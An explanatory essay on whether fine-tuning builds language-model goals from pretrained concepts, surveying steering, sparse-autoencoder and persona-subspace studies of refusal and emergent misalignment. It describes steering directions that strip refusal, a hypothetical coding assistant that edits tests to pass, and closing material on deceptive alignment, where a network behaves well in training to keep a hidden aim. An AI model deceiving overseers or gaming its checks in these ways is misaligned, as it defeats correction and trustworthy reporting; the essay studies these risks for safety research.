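# Goals built from pretrained concepts: are they easier to understand or quicker to change?

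## What it means for training to build a goal out of existing concepts

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then train again to behave in a particular way, usually as a helpful assistant. Before the second training starts, the network already represents many human concepts, such as deceit or the manner of a careful doctor. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with whether AI systems pursue what people intend, disagree about what follows if the second training forms a model's goals out of those concepts instead of new ones. Some expect such goals to be human-like, so that people can find them inside the network and name them. Others expect them to change quickly, because one concept is linked to many behaviours and a little training may bring in all of them together.

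### How a network holds a concept

In the first phase, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous amount of mostly human-written text. An algorithm gradually adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes, to improve these predictions. Predicting text well takes a surprising amount of psychology. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows.

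Post-training is all later training that shapes behaviour. It includes fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Post-training shapes the Assistant, the character a chat model answers as. Alignment researchers use "persona" for any character a model can simulate, with its traits, beliefs and aims. According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, post-training mostly picks out and refines one of these personas.

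While a model reads, each layer of the network turns every fragment of text into a long list of numbers, its activations. A list of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, and many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in that space. The simplest way to find one is to collect prompts that contain the concept and prompts that lack it, average the activations of each group (μ₁ and μ₀), and take the difference, scaled to length one:

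v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of such a direction. To measure the concept, a researcher projects a new activation onto v and sees how far along v it lies. To intervene, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes, or removes v from them, and observes what changes. This is called steering. It is the stronger test, because a direction can track a concept that doesn't affect what the model does next. For instance, steering with a direction for harmful requests can make a safety-trained model answer requests it would normally refuse, or refuse harmless ones.

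Treating concepts as directions is a simplification. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the idea, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false, because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Many examples support the weak version, but it is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. Karlekar and colleagues also warn that a direction learned from one style of prompt often fails on another. The direction may reflect something that merely accompanied the concept in the first set of prompts, or the network may encode the concept differently in the two settings.

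Unlike subtracting averages, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to know in advance which concept to look for. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each of a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. People then read the texts on which a feature is active and name it. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Lee and colleagues recount that when researchers amplified this feature, the model tended to write about the bridge.

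Several experiments also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so that the layer computes with W + BA. *LoRA* (2021) reports that this reduced the number of trained parameters for GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000. Researchers who study model goals also like the method because an update of rank r can write to only r directions in a matrix's output. At rank one, everything the fine-tuning adds to that output lies along a single line, which a researcher can inspect or delete.

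### Co-option

The idea of putting an old structure to a new use has a longer history in biology. In *Exaptation*, the palaeontologists Gould and Vrba (1982) complained that their colleagues used "adaptation" both for features that natural selection built for their present job and for any feature that is useful now, whatever its origin. They kept "adaptation" for the first kind and coined "exaptation" for useful features that arose for some other reason, or for no reason. Co-option is the step by which such a feature takes on its new role.

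Gould and Vrba's leading example was feathers, which on a common account first kept animals warm and only later served for flight. They said that a small running dinosaur, ancestral to birds and covered in feathers, would settle the matter. Fossils have since come close to supplying that evidence. According to Live Science's *Exaptation*, the earliest feathers belonged to dinosaurs that could not fly.

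During pretraining, a representation of deceit helps a language model predict text with liars in it. If post-training then gives that representation a role in steering the model's own answers, it has co-opted the concept. The old use can continue alongside the new one, as feathers still keep birds warm. Gould and Vrba's main warning, that a feature's present use doesn't show where it came from, applies here too. A direction that controls a chat model's behaviour may have come from pretraining or post-training, and researchers have to look at the model before post-training to find out which.

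*Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, objects that a penguin's wing is simply an older structure modified by selection, and that a change of function needs no separate term. Gould and Vrba had already granted part of this, writing that a co-opted structure seldom suits its new role perfectly and goes on to acquire "secondary adaptations". The distinction between reusing a structure and modifying it is just as blurred in a neural network, where reuse is a matter of degree because post-training can reuse a representation and reshape it in the same run.

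Marks and colleagues compare deep learning to the evolution of vertebrate forelimbs. Evolution adapted the same basic set of bones, inherited from a common ancestor, to different purposes in different animals, rather than giving one animal a separate new limb for each task. They argue that deep learning probably has a similar bias towards reuse. A pretrained model can already simulate people who pursue aims, so adapting that ability should be an easier way to fit the post-training data than building a new kind of agency from scratch.

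The analogy with evolution is weak in places because the two processes make changes differently. Evolution tries out random variations in a population and keeps the survivors. Gradient descent, the algorithm behind nearly all neural network training, works on a single network. It calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, then changes all the weights at once. *Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms* describes a network with two identical modules and a check that ruins the output whenever they disagree. A random mutation will almost never alter both modules in the same way, so selection preserves them as they are, whereas gradient descent can easily alter both together. Evolution keeps old structures partly because coordinated change is improbable, and that constraint is much weaker for a network trained by gradient descent.

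Evolution and gradient descent are more alike than they seem, though. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) showed that when mutations are small, simple evolutionary procedures are equivalent, averaged over noise, to forms of gradient descent. Both processes change a system in small steps from its current state, and that is probably the part of the analogy worth keeping. It makes the reuse of existing concepts a reasonable first guess about post-training, but only experiments on models can confirm it.

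### Goals, traits and habits

A goal here means a lasting disposition, across situations, to choose actions for their results. A trait, such as politeness or flattery, is weaker because it is a regular way of behaving that need not aim at any result. A habit is a response that a situation triggers whether or not the result is still worth having.

Psychologists test whether an animal is acting from a goal or a habit by training a rat to press a lever for food, making the food worthless to it, for example by making the rat ill after eating it, and then checking whether it still presses. *Predictive representations* (2024) summarises findings that rats press less after moderate training, as one would expect if they had been pressing for the food, but keep pressing after very long training. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes the difference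 as one of memory, because the animal has some representation of the goal in mind during a goal-directed action but not during a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that experimenters will mistake goal-directed actions for habits if the procedure never really makes the outcome worthless to the animal.

Researchers have no established method for attributing goals to language models, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through mazes drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the target square every time, which looks like acting for a result. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up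 the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards it, which looks more like the behaviour of the overtrained rat.

Stated preferences are no more reliable a guide, because a model can rank outcomes consistently without doing better work for the ones it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings were coherent, predicting choices not used in the fitting with 94% accuracy on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations after being told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who could not see this promise preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2%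 of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the models had room to do better. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but the promised outcome had some effect, since they did worse work for harmful causes.

This matters because most experiments on reused concepts measure traits rather than goals. Even studies of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour, rely largely on models' answers to questions. A model that gives malicious answers may or may not plan for malicious ends when it has tools and time, so its answers are sometimes only weak evidence of its goals.

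### Three ways to arrive at one goal

Suppose post-training rewards a coding assistant whenever its code passes a set of automated tests, and the assistant comes to value passing them. Training could have produced this value through at least three different changes inside the model.

Training might link the behaviour to a single existing concept, such as the conscientious engineer, who treats a passed test as a sign that the code works, or the student who games exams. An assistant built on either character would earn the reward. But if a test were faulty, an assistant built on the engineer would report the fault, while one built on the student would write whatever output passes the test. Gaming exams is not specific to programming, so the second assistant might also cut corners in a legal summary, despite having no training on legal work.

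Training could also build a goal from a blend of concepts, such as diligence, eagerness for approval and reluctance to leave a job unfinished. People have names for each of these concepts but not for the blend. Marks and colleagues report such a case, in which a direction that makes a model behave in an "evil" way breaks down into finer features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Predicting what a blended goal will do requires knowing the strength of each concept as well as its name, since eagerness for approval may dominate while a user is watching and diligence when nobody is.

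Training might instead build something new. The assistant could develop an internal estimate of how close the current files are to making the test program report success, and learn to do whatever raises that estimate. It would edit the tests as readily as the code without having taken on a dishonest character, and its conversation about medicine or history might not change. Post-trained models contain some representations that their pretrained versions lack. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which these made up less than 1% of features, and they note that such features often concern refusals or the chat format. They also concede that reused representations may be easier to interpret, in which case current tools would undercount the new ones.

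These assistants would behave much the same on ordinary tasks. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* concludes that researchers cannot separate rival motives by cataloguing what a model does on typical prompts, and that they need evidence from inside the network and from interventions designed to make the rival motives produce different behaviour. Such interventions are easy to devise for the coding assistant. Researchers could plant a wrong test, give the assistant permission to edit the test files, or mirror the rat experiment by telling it that the tests no longer count for anything.

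### The two claims

The legibility and abrupt-change claims both concern goals that post-training forms by co-opting pretrained concepts. The legibility claim is that outsiders can detect such a goal, name it correctly and use it to predict behaviour in new situations, and that they can do this better than for a goal that rests on new representations. The abrupt-change claim is that a small change in training, input or internal activation can then produce a large change in behaviour across many domains, with few precursors (measurable signs that come first and predict the change). If post-training mostly builds new machinery instead, both claims apply to few goals.

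Legibility involves three achievements, and one can occur without the others. Detection, for example, can fail even when the behaviour is familiar. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that post-training has taught to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might simulate a well-informed character who lies, or it might switch, for those questions only, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. The output is deceptive in both cases, but in the second no simulated character is lying, so a detector for deceit may miss it.

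Researchers can misname a concept even when a model's activations contain the information needed to detect it. Lee and colleagues describe a small model that learned the board game Othello from records of play. A linear classifier using the model's activations distinguished white stones from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers labeled the stones "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. Even a correctly named direction may predict badly, as Karlekar and colleagues found when the prompt style changed.

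"Abrupt" is also ambiguous, because it depends on what one plots behaviour against. The most natural choice is training steps, where a change is abrupt if most of it falls within a small part of the run. Another is dose, the amount of a direction that a researcher injects. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the open model Gemma-3-27B that tracks which of two tasks the model prefers. They added it to the text of the first task and subtracted it from the text of the second. As the dose went from −6% to +6% of the typical size of an activation, the model's chance of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

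The third choice is context, which changes only what the model reads. In the same study, harmless tasks scored 4.52 points higher than harmful ones on the direction when the model answered as the Assistant. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher, and the model's choices as that character had a slight negative correlation with its choices as the Assistant.

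These senses are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. Write P for the probability of some behaviour, c for the strength of a concept in the activations, and t for training time. If behaviour depends on training through c, then

dP/dt = (dP/dc) × (dc/dt)

Gilg and colleagues' experiment shows that the first factor can be large, but it provides no evidence about the second, the speed at which training strengthens a concept. If that speed is low and steady, behaviour may still change within a short stretch of training, once c enters the steep range. But c will have been rising for some time before then, so anyone measuring it would have had a warning sign.

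So the two claims can both be true. Legibility is how well an outsider can read a goal at a given moment, and abruptness is how much behaviour changes from one moment to the next. A single cause might even produce both, because a whole, familiar character such as the exam-gamer is easy to recognise and brings a lot of behaviour with it when it arrives. Co-option need not be sudden, though. Pievani and Serrelli (2011) stress that exaptation was never a theory of evolution by leaps, and on Gould and Vrba's account feathered animals needed a long series of further changes before they flew. The claims conflict only over whether researchers get warning of a change. If researchers know which concept to watch and can see it strengthen before behaviour changes, they have warning, even though the change may be steep. If they can recognise the concept only after the model has begun to act on it, both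 claims can be true of the same model.

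## Evidence that fine-tuning reuses concepts from pretraining

Both claims depend on post-training reusing concepts a model already has. The neatest demonstration of this concerns reasoning rather than character. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, and these models often backtrack by writing "Wait", abandoning a line of argument and trying another. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated whether this training creates backtracking from scratch.

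Ward and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B, a base model (one that has had only pretraining), with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the same network after fine-tuning on reasoning. The reasoning model wrote solutions to 300 problems, and a third model marked where the solutions backtracked. The researchers then ran this text through both models and recorded the activations shortly before each backtrack, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. They subtracted the average activation over the text to get one direction for each model. The base model's direction came entirely from activations that reasoning training had not changed.

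Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack much more, about as much as adding its own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, whereas two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero.

A direction taken from the base model controlled backtracking in the reasoning-trained model but not in the base model itself. Both results fit the explanation that the representation survived fine-tuning while the later layers came to respond to it differently. If training had built a new representation, the base model's direction should not have controlled the new behaviour. If training had only made an existing backtracking mechanism run more often, the direction should have worked in the base model too. This is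 the closest parallel in a language model to Gould and Vrba's example of feathers, an existing trait that was later put to a new use.

Nobody knows what the direction represented in the base model. Ward and colleagues suspect it was some more abstract concept, since the direction doesn't directly raise the probability of words like "wait". It is active across much of the text, even where there is no backtracking, and some backtracks happen without it, so it is probably one of several inputs to the behaviour. The base model's failure to backtrack may also depend on how the researchers made the vector, which was by averaging activations. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) induces particular reasoning behaviours in a base model with vectors optimised directly to reproduce the reasoning model's next token wherever the two models disagree. If a vector of that kind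 can make a base model backtrack, reasoning training mostly changed when the behaviour occurs. That would still be co-option, but with a smaller change of function than Ward and colleagues' result suggests.

### One dictionary for two models

A single direction in a single model is a small sample. Sparse autoencoders allow a broader check. An autoencoder trained on a base model learns its dictionary only from that model's activations, so if post-training adds many new concepts, the dictionary should reconstruct the chat model's activations poorly.

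*SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) tested whether a dictionary trained on a base model also works on its chat version. The test replaced a middle layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base dictionary did nearly as well as one trained on the chat model itself, and the result was similar for a small Qwen model. The dictionary could not reconstruct unusually large activations, which made up fewer than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at special tokens such as the one that opens a text. Transfer also failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much between the base and chat versions.

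Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six pairs of models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths in each, in *Feature Drift*. Reconstruction got worse by 7–8% when they moved a base dictionary from the base model processing ordinary text to the chat model processing conversations. Most of that loss came from the change of text, and switching models added only 2–3%.

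Successful transfer would be weak evidence of reuse if fine-tuning barely altered the activations, so Galichin and colleagues looked only at tokens where the two models' activations differed substantially, about 13–17% of the total. The models shared just 10–50% of their active features on these tokens, so fine-tuning had changed which features were active, a process they call feature drift. But the base dictionary's error was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the gap between the two models, so the dictionary still captured a good part of what was different about the chat model.

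They then examined refusal, which chat models learn in post-training. In the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, they picked the 64 features from the base dictionary whose activity rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. The same procedure picked 64 features in the base model, and only five features were in both sets. Removing a combination of the chat model's 64 features from the activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests about half the time. The combination built from the base model's 64 features was much weaker. Removing it cut safe responses only to about 70%, and adding it caused hardly any refusals of harmless requests.

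Refusal therefore seems to run largely on features the base model already had but used in other contexts. Co-option can change what a concept causes, as with backtracking, or what activates it, as with refusal. But the combined features had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the full refusal direction, so they accounted for about a quarter of its squared length. The rest could be new, or the dictionary could have missed it.

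Reconstruction scores are also averages, so the small share of features that post-training adds would hardly change them. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one shared dictionary for a base model and its fine-tuned version. Many features that had looked exclusive to the chat model turned out to be artefacts of the method, but a better method still found some that were specific to it. What fine-tuning adds may also be concentrated near the output. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that writes by filling in masked text. It found that the base model's dictionary transferred well to the fine-tuned model except at the deepest layer.

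### The Assistant before post-training

A shared dictionary shows that the two models have most of their features in common, but it doesn't show whether post-training reuses whole characters. Marks and colleagues point to features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that are active on pretraining text where people show those traits, and that produce the same traits in the Assistant when researchers amplify them. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to locate the Assistant itself.

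Lu and colleagues had three chat models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role to get a point, then looked for the direction along which the points varied most. In all three models, fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end of this direction, and professionals such as evaluators and analysts were at the other. The model's default voice was almost at the professional extreme. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the roles, which gives a direction close to the first.

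Two tests suggest that the axis predates post-training. When the base version of Gemma 2 27B processed answers that its chat version had written, the main directions of variation in its activations were nearly identical to the chat version's. Some of that similarity must come from the answers themselves, since answers written as a consultant differ from answers written as a ghost, and any competent text predictor will register the difference. The second test avoids this problem. Lu and colleagues added the axis from chat models to the activations of the corresponding base models, which then completed openings such as "My job is to". With the axis added, the base models described supportive and professional work, such as therapy or consulting, more often and religious callings less often. When the openings prompted them to describe themselves, they mentioned friendliness and kindness more.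 The axis seems to have started as a representation of helpful people and become associated with being an AI later.

Steering along this axis also has a large effect on the finished chat models. A Qwen model playing an economist first said it was a language model made by Alibaba, but after some steering away from the Assistant end, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant end made models less likely to go along with prompts that cast them as harmful characters. When Lu and colleagues kept activations from falling below the Assistant's typical value on the axis, harmful responses to such prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability. Without this limit, activations drifted well away from the Assistant end over conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature, but stayed close to it in coding conversations.

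Lu and colleagues studied only the end point of pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examines how such directions form, using 17 copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in pretraining. Base models don't reliably follow instructions to adopt a trait, so the researchers described a character instead. One version of the character, "Alex", intends to cause harm, and another is harmless. The model then writes what Alex would do after finding a neighbour's wallet. The contrast between the two versions gives a direction for evil, and the researchers found directions for sycophancy, rudeness and humour in the same way.

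Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Earlier copies of the model could not write coherently enough for the method to work, so the concepts may have formed even earlier. These early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, yet they could steer the finished chat model, and later versions generally had a stronger effect. The evil direction's effect stopped growing very early, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Most of the pattern held in a second model, Apertus-8B, but evil directions taken from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on its chat version.

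These results clearly show that several character traits originate in pretraining, but not that post-training works through those traits. Even if a researcher can push the Assistant towards malice by adding a direction, fine-tuning on bad data may make it malicious by a different route. Testing this requires interfering with the concept during fine-tuning.

### Blocking a persona during fine-tuning

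*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model. Before any fine-tuning on bad advice, Nadaf had the model write an answer under a neutral prompt, then process that answer under two other prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the answer's tokens were identical each time, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker, not from the answer's content.

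Nadaf collected these differences over many answers and kept the four directions that captured most of them. Together they span a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activations. Repeating the procedure for medicine, finance, sport and programming gave four such subspaces. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two subspaces of k dimensions each, a standard measure of their overlap is

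overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / k

where ‖UᵀV‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones, and for two random subspaces of this size it averages 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The four persona subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, which is 657 times the random level.

That ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because almost anything a model represents consistently will overlap more than random directions do. Subspaces for writing style, which Nadaf extracted in the same way, overlapped across domains by 0.801, about 1,000 times the random level. Comparing the persona core (what the four domains share) with the corresponding core for style is more informative. They overlap by only 0.182, so the persona core isn't just a matter of tone. It overlaps even less with a core for topic, at 0.097.

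Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations at every step. If the columns of P are the subspace's directions, each activation h became

h − PPᵀh

Without this intervention, a judge model rated 27.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a broad set of questions as both misaligned and coherent. With it, the figure was 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size instead left it at 27.5%. The model's answers became more coherent on average with the intervention, so it didn't simply break the model.

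The persona subspace overlaps considerably with the Assistant Axis, with an average cosine similarity of 0.565. But misalignment still fell to zero when Nadaf removed only the part perpendicular to the Assistant direction, which suggests that the subspace isn't just the Assistant direction. A more serious weakness is that the random subspace used for comparison matched the persona subspace in size but not in how much of the model's activity it carried. Removing a heavily used subspace may have larger effects whatever it represents, and Nadaf didn't control for that.

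Adding the subspace to the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on bad advice, produced misalignment. At five increasing strengths, the share of misaligned answers was 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. The last figure is well above the level that fine-tuning had reached. At least 98% of the answers remained coherent. Adding a random vector of the same length produced no misalignment at any of these strengths.

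Nadaf also tried leaving the activations alone and preventing fine-tuning from changing weights along the same directions. This made no difference, with 26.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 26.7% without this restriction. The comparison isn't perfect, because these runs trained fewer of the model's weight matrices, but the result makes sense if fine-tuning co-opts the persona. Training can use a representation without rewriting it, because changes elsewhere can activate it more often. After fine-tuning, the misalignment depended less on the subspace, and removing the subspace from the finished model's activations eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

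### Does variety in the bad data matter?

If training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice both draw on the same reckless character, training on a mixture might have a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. Nadaf tested this with a fixed amount of bad data, about 230,000 tokens, either all from one domain or spread over four. Nadaf then measured the log-probability, in nats (natural-log units), that the model assigned to misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

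As a baseline, Nadaf merged the LoRA updates from the four separate runs into one model without further training. Adding up the effects of the four runs would have been a poor baseline, because one domain alone takes the measure close to its ceiling. The model trained on the mixture was 12.6 nats above the merged model and 13.0 nats above a model trained on an equally varied mixture of harmless data.

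So the effect is superadditive but small. It accounts for about a tenth of the total movement, since the varied harmless data alone produced 115 nats against 128 for the bad data, and it fell well short of the threshold Nadaf had set in advance. It also depends on the measure. When Nadaf subtracted the log-probability of good answers, which also rises under fine-tuning, the comparison with the merged model reversed. The four-domain model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, against an average of 15.4% for single domains, but that difference could be chance, and a mixture of just programming and finance reached 41.0%. These results are weak evidence that varied bad data is worse than concentrated bad data, and somewhat better evidence that variety doesn't dilute the harm.

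Stronger evidence for a common structure comes from models that other researchers had fine-tuned separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. After correcting for shifts that any fine-tuning might cause, Nadaf found that the models' activations had moved in nearly the same direction. Their similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random updates.

### What Nadaf's experiments leave open

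The main experiments use one model with 14 billion parameters, though Nadaf cites work by Drake and Eberstadt in which the same kind of removal reduced misalignment in models of two other sizes. A more important limitation is that the subspace may not come from pretraining. Nadaf extracted it from a chat model, so it existed before the fine-tuning on bad advice but not necessarily before post-training. Safety training might have created or sharpened a contrast between reckless and cautious speakers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found directions in early pretraining that make an earlier origin plausible, but they used different models and a different method, and nobody has shown that those directions match Nadaf's subspace.

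The removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. The model's score for giving bad advice in the trained domain fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This is partly a result of the scoring, because the same judgement of alignment determines both results, so anything that makes all answers good will appear to remove the narrow behaviour. But Nadaf cannot rule out that the intervention took away the model's capacity to portray any bad character. That possibility matters for anyone hoping to use the method as a defence, and for any claim that the subspace is specific to misalignment. It matters less for the question of reuse, because if a model cannot learn to give reckless advice without a representation of reckless people, then its fine-tuning depended on that representation.

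### From features back to documents

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) started with the concepts that bad fine-tuning strengthens and looked for text from which the models might have learned them. They fine-tuned four open chat models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, and made a control version of each from good answers in the same field. They then used sparse autoencoders to find which features were more active in the harmful version than in the control.

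Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment and concerned things like the structure of a conversation. Among the rest, features for manipulation, sarcasm, role-play and requests for an "uncensored" assistant grew stronger in every model, while features for refusal, empathy and the Assistant's identity grew weaker. The researchers picked 126 promising features and amplified them one at a time in models fine-tuned on good answers. Twenty-five of them caused coherent misalignment, which random features from the same pool almost never did. Amplifying the strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. This feature resembles the "toxic persona" feature that earlier work found in GPT-4o.

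Steering could also reduce misalignment. In a Llama model fine-tuned on harmful medical answers, amplifying a feature for the Assistant's role lowered misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. But the amount that fine-tuning had strengthened a feature did not predict how much misalignment it could cause, so looking for the features that changed most would have been a poor way to find the ones that mattered.

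Vetter and colleagues then ran one million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated 23 of the causal features. The top documents included fan pages about fictional villains, stories of domination and submission, first-person accounts of abuse, and, for the sarcasm features, mocking opinion pieces on many subjects. The models' developers have not published their pretraining data, so the documents came from an open collection of similar web text. The ranking therefore shows what kind of writing activates a feature, but doesn't prove that the model learned the feature from such writing.

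The researchers tried to cause misalignment by fine-tuning models on this human text. For three features, they selected the 1,000 most suitable documents, had a model write a user request that each could answer, and cleaned up the formatting while preserving the content. Fine-tuning on these pairs never produced clear misalignment. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in Gemma 3 27B, and a third of that model's answers were incoherent. When a language model instead wrote a new question and answer inspired by each document, fine-tuning Gemma 3 27B on those pairs produced 10.4% misaligned answers, with fewer than 10% incoherent. Pairs inspired by random documents produced 4.0% with the same settings, so the villainous content contributed much of the effect.

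Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the Assistant's role instead of teaching a new one. A web page about a villain describes somebody else, but in a question-and-answer pair with a villainous answer, the Assistant itself speaks as the villain. This would explain why so little data is enough, and why pairs made from one model's feature also misaligned another model. But the synthetic pairs differed from the web pages in wording as well as format, and the researchers did not test pairs written by people, which would separate the two effects. Their method for comparing models also detects only changes in features the dictionary already contains, so it would have missed any new features that the harmful fine-tuning created.

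### How strong the evidence is

Showing that fine-tuning reuses a concept from pretraining requires establishing that a concept in the earlier model corresponds to one in the later model, that it has a causal role in the new behaviour, and that it originated in pretraining. The studies differ most on the last two points.

| Study | Test of causal role | Link to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | Adding the direction induces backtracking | Direct: taken from a base model |
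| Galichin and colleagues | Removing or adding features controls refusal | Direct: dictionary trained on a base model |
| Lu and colleagues | Steering changes the chat model's persona | Fairly direct: the axis also works in base models |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Adding directions changes traits in the chat model | Direct: taken from early pretraining |
| Nadaf | Removal during fine-tuning prevents misalignment, and injection causes it | None: taken from a chat model |
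| Vetter and colleagues | Steering features raises or lowers misalignment | Indirect: similar web documents |

The correspondence between concepts before and after post-training is well supported, with several methods finding it in several model families and fairly few exceptions. There is also good evidence that these concepts can control behaviour. Evidence that training works through them is much weaker, because among these studies only Nadaf's removed a concept during fine-tuning, and it did not link that concept to pretraining. Extracting the reckless-speaker subspace from a base model and then blocking it during fine-tuning would test whether training works through a concept that was already there. Nadaf considers extraction from a base or intermediate checkpoint one of the most valuable measurements still to make.

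Fine-tuning probably often reuses concepts from pretraining, at least for refusal and for traits such as recklessness. The evidence is weaker for goals, because none of these experiments tested whether a model that reuses a pretrained persona then chooses actions for their results.

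## The argument that goals built from human concepts can be understood

Even if post-training forms goals out of pretrained concepts, people may not be able to understand them. Training might use a familiar concept in an unfamiliar way, or the network's version of a concept might differ from the human one. Anyone who argues that these goals can be understood has to explain why both problems are unlikely. The main ideas behind that argument predate chatbots.

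### Pointing to a concept

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers networks that choose actions by searching through possible plans for the one that scores best on an internal objective. Developers don't write this objective. Training rewards behaviour, so the network can end up with any objective that leads to the rewarded behaviour. Suppose training rewards a network for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. A network that seeks doors and a network that seeks red things will earn the same reward. The two would behave differently only in a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door.

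With enough varied training, the network will probably come to represent what training rewards. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two forms this can take. If the network internalises the training objective, its search optimises for that objective. If it merely models the objective, its own aim can be something else. Such a network might behave well during training so that training doesn't change its aim, then pursue that aim later, which they call deceptive alignment. They think this requires a network that has an aim extending beyond the next training update, represents what training selects for, and predicts that the selection will end.

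In an intermediate case, the network models the training objective, and training then modifies the network's own aim to "point to" that model. A pointer is like a note that reads "make my grandmother's soup", while an internalised objective is like a copy of her recipe. The note is shorter and stays correct if she improves the recipe, but it only works for someone who can find out what the recipe is. Hubinger and colleagues expect a pointer to need less information than a full internal copy, although the network has to spend time working out what it points to.

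They were pessimistic about pointers because a network needs a model of the training objective before its aim can point to that objective. If the network already has a different aim when it forms that model, it may start to deceive instead. Once it behaves perfectly for its own reasons, training has little effect on its aim.

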